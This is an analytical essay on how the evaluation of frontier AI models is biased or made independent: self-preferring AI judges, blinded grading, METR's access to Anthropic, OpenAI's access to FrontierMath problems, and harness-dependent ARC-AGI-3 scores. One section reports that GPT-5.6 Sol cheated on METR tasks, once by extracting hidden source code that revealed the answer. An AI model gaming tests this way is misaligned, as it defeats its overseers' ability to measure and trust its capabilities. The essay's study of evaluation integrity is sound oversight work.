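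The February figure puts some limit on how common such errors could have been. If 60% of the work had been at AL3 in February, wrongly promoting one in ten of those tasks would have produced an index of at least 6%, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. So either the rating model rarely made this mistake or few tasks were near the boundary at the time. The rise in the index is therefore easier to believe than its exact value, provided that Anthropic used the same rating model and instructions for both months.

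The records could also mislead an honest rater. A researcher who solves a problem on a walk leaves no trace in Slack, whereas a request to Claude leaves a full transcript. The score also depends heavily on how an index weights tasks. If Claude leads 26 one-hour tasks out of 100, and each of the other 74 takes a person eight hours, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only 4% of the hours.

Some of Anthropic's other figures depend less on judgment. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Software can count lines of code, much as officials measure the distance of a ski jump, but readers can't tell from a line count who had the idea.

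Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other AI companies could produce the same index, with outside bodies validating it. As a modest first step, people who don't work for Anthropic could rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give embedded outside evaluators access similar to its employees', which would make this possible.

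### Whether models favor their own work

An AI model used as a judge can be biased even though it has no financial or career stake in the outcome. One such bias is self-preference, the model's tendency to score its own output higher than other judges do.

The standard early experiment comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then had each model compare its own summaries with those written by other models and by people. The models tended to favor their own, although human readers considered the summaries about equally good.

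Although the summaries carried no names, GPT-4 could tell which of two it had written 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To find out whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 extra training at recognizing their own text. For comparison, they also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as judging which summary was longer. The better the models became at recognizing their own text, the more strongly they favored their own summaries. This is decent evidence that recognition contributes to the bias, though only for summaries and for models that are now old.

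Recognition may not be the whole explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that models overrate text to which they assign a high probability, whoever wrote it. On this account, a model favors its own writing because it assigns that writing a high probability, and it need not recognize the writing as its own.

### Telling favoritism from real quality

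If model A picks its own answer over model B's 78% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. To tell bias from good judgment, researchers need a benchmark, and they have used three kinds.

The most obvious way to measure a model's self-preference is to compare its judgments with people's. If model A prefers its own answers in 78% of pairs and people prefer them in 70% of the same pairs, A's self-preference is 8 percentage points. *Play Favorites* (2025), by Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, used a statistical version of this comparison on more than 5,000 answers that human experts had also rated. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the experts' ratings justified. They also favored other models from the same developer, so a company doesn't solve the problem by having one of its models grade another.

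*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested self-preference on problems in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming with known answers, so the results didn't depend on anyone's taste. Much of the stronger models' self-preference was legitimate, because their answers were better. It was harmful when a model had got the question wrong. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answers. Having the model reason at length before it gave a verdict reduced the bias.

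Even that comparison can overstate favoritism. A model that got a hard problem wrong will often misjudge others' answers to it too, because it can't identify the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, therefore compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer and for another model's wrong answer. If the rates were 60% and 55%, only 5 points could come from authorship, and the rest would come from poor judging. When the researchers applied this test to results from earlier-style tests, only about half of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant.

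Self-preference is real but probably smaller than the first experiments implied, and it is worst on tasks that are too hard for the judge. For the index, Anthropic's models judged how much of the work Claude had done rather than how good it was, and none of these experiments tested quite that. A Claude model could be neutral on that question. Somebody could check fairly cheaply by giving the same records to a rival company's model.

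### Hiding authorship from a judge that knows the style

Removing names often reduces human judges' bias somewhat. But a model may recognize its own style without a name, so an organizer has to disguise the text itself.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), Mahbub and Feng reduced self-preference by replacing just a few words with synonyms. But when they removed the differences in style more completely, the bias came back. They suggest that a model can recognize its own work at several levels, so when the wording no longer identifies it, the model may respond to the choice of content or the order of the argument.

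Heavy editing also changes the answer that the organizer wanted to grade, and it can introduce a mistake or repair one. For most purposes, it seems better to recuse a model from grading its own work or a related model's, and to use models from several developers for the rest of the panel. Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes, as the three that ruled on Kalshi's questions did.

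### A developer's own test with blinded graders

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) shows how far a developer can go in blinding a test of its own products. It covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or building a spreadsheet. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied a finished example of each. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared that example with a model's attempt, without being told which was which, and rated the model's as better, worse or about as good.

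Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, won the first round. Graders rated just under half of its work as good as or better than the professional's, a higher share than for OpenAI's own GPT-5. OpenAI probably didn't rig the grading, since it published results in which a rival came first. But it does stand to gain from the test, and by December 2025 it was advertising a figure of 70.9% for its new GPT-5.2.

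The blinding gave imperfect protection. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may recognize its phrasing or the way it lays out a slide, and the graders were comparing a model's work with a person's, which is easier to tell apart than the work of two models. OpenAI also chose the occupations, recruited the graders and paid them, so the grading was blinded but not independent.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which two human experts agreed with each other. But as in the clinical trials, a few disagreements matter a great deal if they mostly go the same way, and a grader built on an OpenAI model might well score OpenAI's other models more favorably. Comparing its errors on OpenAI's work with its errors on everyone else's would test this.

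Anthropic could use this design in its staff surveys. It could ask staff to grade finished projects, some by junior researchers and some by the model, with the names removed, rather than asking 16 people whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Staff would still have a stake in the answer, but they would find it harder to grade in their own interest.

### What insiders know that outsiders don't

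Outsiders make mistakes too, and sometimes the people with a stake are closer to the truth. In November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, based on internal data and about 15 staff interviews. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

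METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration before it saw the data. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed outside researcher, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before the report, had put it at 1.5 or more. Anthropic's figure was closer to METR's eventual estimate than Greenblatt's was, so anyone who had dismissed it as self-interested would have been further off.

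The agreement is less independent than it looks, because METR got its data from Anthropic. The main benchmark figure, a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, also uses Anthropic's version of a capability index. METR said the staff's reports of "dramatic uplift" were challenging to interpret. A researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait as long for an experiment to finish. If coding took half her time and nothing else changed, she would complete projects only 1.6 times as fast. Honest, accurate reports from staff about their own work can therefore still mislead readers about the company's progress.

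Outsiders can get a developer's data more easily than they can get the context its staff have. An outsider who reads that a model failed a task may not know that the tools were broken that day. METR's view of what might hold back progress changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and METR relied heavily on two employees it considered the company's best informed on the subject.

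Insiders are also faster than outside evaluators. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the work with METR began earlier in the year. A company that releases a new model every month or two can't wait that long for each decision, whereas a survey of 18 colleagues takes a few days.

These are strong reasons to collect evidence from staff but weaker reasons to let them decide. When Anthropic assessed Sonnet 4.5, the researchers who tried it on their own work for more than two hours also took notes and kept transcripts. Those transcripts contain much of what the researchers knew, and a grader with no shares in the company could read them without learning whether the researcher had answered yes or no.

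## Outside graders of AI systems and how independent they are

A grader with no shares in an AI company can still depend on it for money, access to its models or permission to publish, and the terms vary a great deal. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. By mid-October, a METR team was working inside Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a similar plan with a large consulting firm. OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

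| Arrangement | Who pays the grader | What the grader can see or do | What the developer can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR testing GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's donors | Use the model, including a version without guardrails, and read its raw reasoning | Any conclusion that depends on non-public information |
| METR inside Anthropic | METR's donors | See roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Narrowly defined confidential details, but not findings |
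| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR so far | More than with METR so far |
| Epoch AI running FrontierMath | OpenAI paid for the problems | Test any model and publish the score | Sharing the problems and answers |

OpenAI and Anthropic could have refused any of these arrangements, so a grader that wants to be invited back has some reason not to offend them, even if it takes no payment.

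### Donations, free tokens and future jobs

METR is funded by donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it uses a significant amount of free tokens from AI companies (tokens are the units of text that developers charge for when a model reads or writes). If a developer stopped providing free tokens, METR would have to pay for them or do less testing.

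METR's staff may have a stake of their own. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that METR has to compete with AI companies for the people it hires. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year is in much the same position as an outside judge who hopes the forecasting company will hire her again.

Apollo Research, another evaluator, disagrees about payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as in more established industries, and combines this with a conflict-of-interest policy. This is reasonable, since donors may not fund enough evaluators for every new model. In Gujarat, auditors became far more honest under a system that paid them more per audit and no longer let factories choose or pay them. Payment itself is probably less harmful than payment by someone who can hire a more lenient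 grader next time.

Governments can pay for grading instead of developers. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, so it doesn't need fees from developers, though ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain may not welcome a harsh report. The institute is also one of METR's donors and partners, so agreement between the two about a model is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected graders.

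### OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems

Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without naming its main sponsor, OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and the contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced o3, a model that set a record on the benchmark.

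When Epoch AI named OpenAI as a sponsor, it didn't disclose that OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. It disclosed this only after contributors and researchers raised concerns. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying, so the contract doesn't account for all of the secrecy.

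A model that has seen the answers can score well without being good at mathematics. In a reply on the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that it had only a verbal agreement with OpenAI that the problems would not be used for training. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has kept such a promise. OpenAI could also have benefited without breaking it, because researchers who know what kinds of problems are on a test can work on the skills it requires.

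Epoch's main remedy was to hold back the solutions to 50 problems so it could test models on problems no developer had the answers to. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said at the time that he believed OpenAI's reported score but that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it ran that test, The Decoder reported.

A holdout of 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. If a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose answers OpenAI has, its score on the other 50 would have to be about 13 percentage points lower before chance became an unlikely explanation. OpenAI also received the statements of the held-out problems, so in principle it could have asked its own mathematicians to solve them.

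Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Disclosure seems to help most before people take part, because they can still decline. But Epoch still needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, so a rival developer couldn't independently check the test.

### Two scores for the same model

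Some benchmarks don't need a judge to score answers, but someone still has to decide how to run the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tests models through a harness, a program that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

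On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so that the model can continue from earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
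| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With OpenAI's memory features and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result without those features.

OpenAI had already complained about the official harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better when it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI had a stake in that argument, but it had a point. A person playing one of these games remembers what she was just thinking, so a model that has only its notes is arguably at a disadvantage. ARC Prize wants to compare all developers' models under the same conditions and thinks an AI with truly general intelligence should manage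 with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them, which seems better than choosing one, but other people don't always keep the labels. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison makes Astra's score look nearly 13 times as high as Sol's. On the same harness, it was 8 times as high. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

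A benchmark's maker can also gain attention when a developer advertises a high score. OpenAI's launch page for Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who calls Astra "the best model we’ve ever tested". There is no sign that this affected the scoring, and ARC Prize said in its own report that it wasn't claiming Astra had reached human-level general intelligence.

### How to count a model that cheats

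Cheating complicated METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
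| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten equally long tasks. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if METR discards the cheating attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon would be below the length of those tasks under the first rule and above it under the other two.

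A developer could prefer the longest horizon because it would impress customers, or the shortest because it would help show that the model isn't dangerous. METR's standard rule already counted cheating as failure, so METR couldn't be accused of inventing a rule to suit the result. It also published the alternatives and called none of them a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside assessment can therefore depend on scores the developer produced.

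OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about its evaluation. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only to check for confidential information, and that METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

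A developer's right to block reports can mislead readers even if nobody changes the reports that are published. If four of ten reports are critical and developers block two of those, readers see two critical reports out of eight, or 25% instead of 40%.

### Researchers who judge AI answers to their own questions

Outside graders can also have a reason to mark a model down. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), AI agents wrote papers on two research questions, and the researchers who had originally worked on those questions judged the papers and rejected both.

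These judges probably knew better than anyone what a good answer required. But researchers whose careers depend on this work may not want to find that a machine can do it. They may also have expected a good paper to resemble their own, and marked down an approach they hadn't considered. Neither possibility means they were wrong. Two papers are also too few to establish much about AI research in general.

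Reviewers who hadn't worked on either question could grade the agents' papers alongside human ones, without knowing which were which. Asking the developer's own researchers to grade them would also help. If they also rejected the papers, despite wanting the agents to succeed, the original authors' stake would no longer be a plausible explanation for the rejections.

### Evaluators inside the company

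Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the more developed. CNA reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers and office space but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require limited redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

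Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing a chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs approval before publishing. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. That could be a sensible way to build trust, but an evaluator hoping for more access and freedom has a reason to be agreeable during the review.

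According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. Anthropic became more open to METR's terms as the talks went on. The day before Anthropic announced the deal, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because an employee might not criticize a launch plan in front of her manager.

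Both developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits that description poorly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

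If Accenture found a problem that forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, Accenture's own programmers might lose a tool they use every day. Accenture and Anthropic also each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, so Accenture has reason to want more business from AI developers. Its experience with Claude may help it find faults that other evaluators miss, which is a reason to ask it for evidence rather than a verdict.

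Anthropic acknowledges the conflict of interest in the funding. It says that money from a common pool or the government would be better, but that neither kind of funding exists yet.

### Checking the evaluators' work

Neither Anthropic's terms with METR nor its plan with Accenture includes random re-checks like those in Gujarat. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check whether the conclusions follow. A developer would then find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

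Cotra also thinks it is too early to rely on auditing. An auditor needs a precise claim to check, but developers' claims about whether people might lose control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or disprove. She would rather have outside groups investigate the risks and produce new evidence. Ambiguous forecasts are also hard to confirm or disprove.

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It was unpaid and had access to internal data for about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

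Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said that explaining what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and could help other companies accelerate too. Publication does have risks, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business while it prepares to sell shares, so readers can't tell how much of the secrecy was for safety.

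A second evaluator who signed a confidentiality agreement could see the evidence without publishing it. She could try to reach her own conclusion before reading METR's, then publish only whether she agreed. Someone other than Anthropic would have to choose her, or readers would have the same doubts about her as about METR.

METR has at least shown that it will disagree with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR concluded that one of the company's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic later gave METR more access. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. A grader that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish these disagreements, though they don't prove that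 METR is unbiased.

### Pledges and proposed laws

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic describes as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Each company presumably chooses its own auditor and may well pay it. The auditors would be more independent if someone other than the company chose them.

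As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models, and certification would give a developer some protection in lawsuits. The attorney general could withdraw the designation of an organization that did its job badly. But if developers can choose among several certifiers, the most lenient may attract the most business, as some of Gujarat's auditors did.

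Another California bill from 2025, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct. A register could help expose dishonest auditors, but it would do less about sincere bias, because an auditor can be biased without committing misconduct.

### Security, cost and a shortage of experts

Every outsider who can see a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two attacks on its systems this year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, someone probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

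Evaluators can help protect a company's confidential information by restricting who sees it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only a small group can see the most sensitive. Having the embedded team use Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices should also help, because less data has to leave the company. But this arrangement makes the evaluators less independent, since Anthropic controls the equipment they use.

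Testing can also be expensive. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, depending on the harness and the level of reasoning. That is a small expense for OpenAI but a large one for a university group that wants to repeat the test. A developer could pay for repeat runs through a fund it doesn't control, so that it doesn't choose who does the work.

Outside evaluators may struggle to get enough expertise. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get teams of examiners, who rotate and follow methods developed over decades. He still thinks METR's six evaluators are better than none, and wants the number to grow as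 the models become more capable.

A team of six can't read everything, but it could deter carelessness by checking a random sample of incidents and test results, as the re-checkers did in Gujarat. This works only for things that Anthropic has recorded. To learn about a test that nobody ran, or a worry that nobody wrote down, the team has to talk to employees.

The shortage of evaluators also limits random assignment. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but only a few groups can assess the most advanced AI models, and some of them already work with the developer being assessed. Until there are more, a pooled fund could at least stop Anthropic from paying Accenture directly, though Anthropic could still pick Accenture unless the fund also chose the evaluator.
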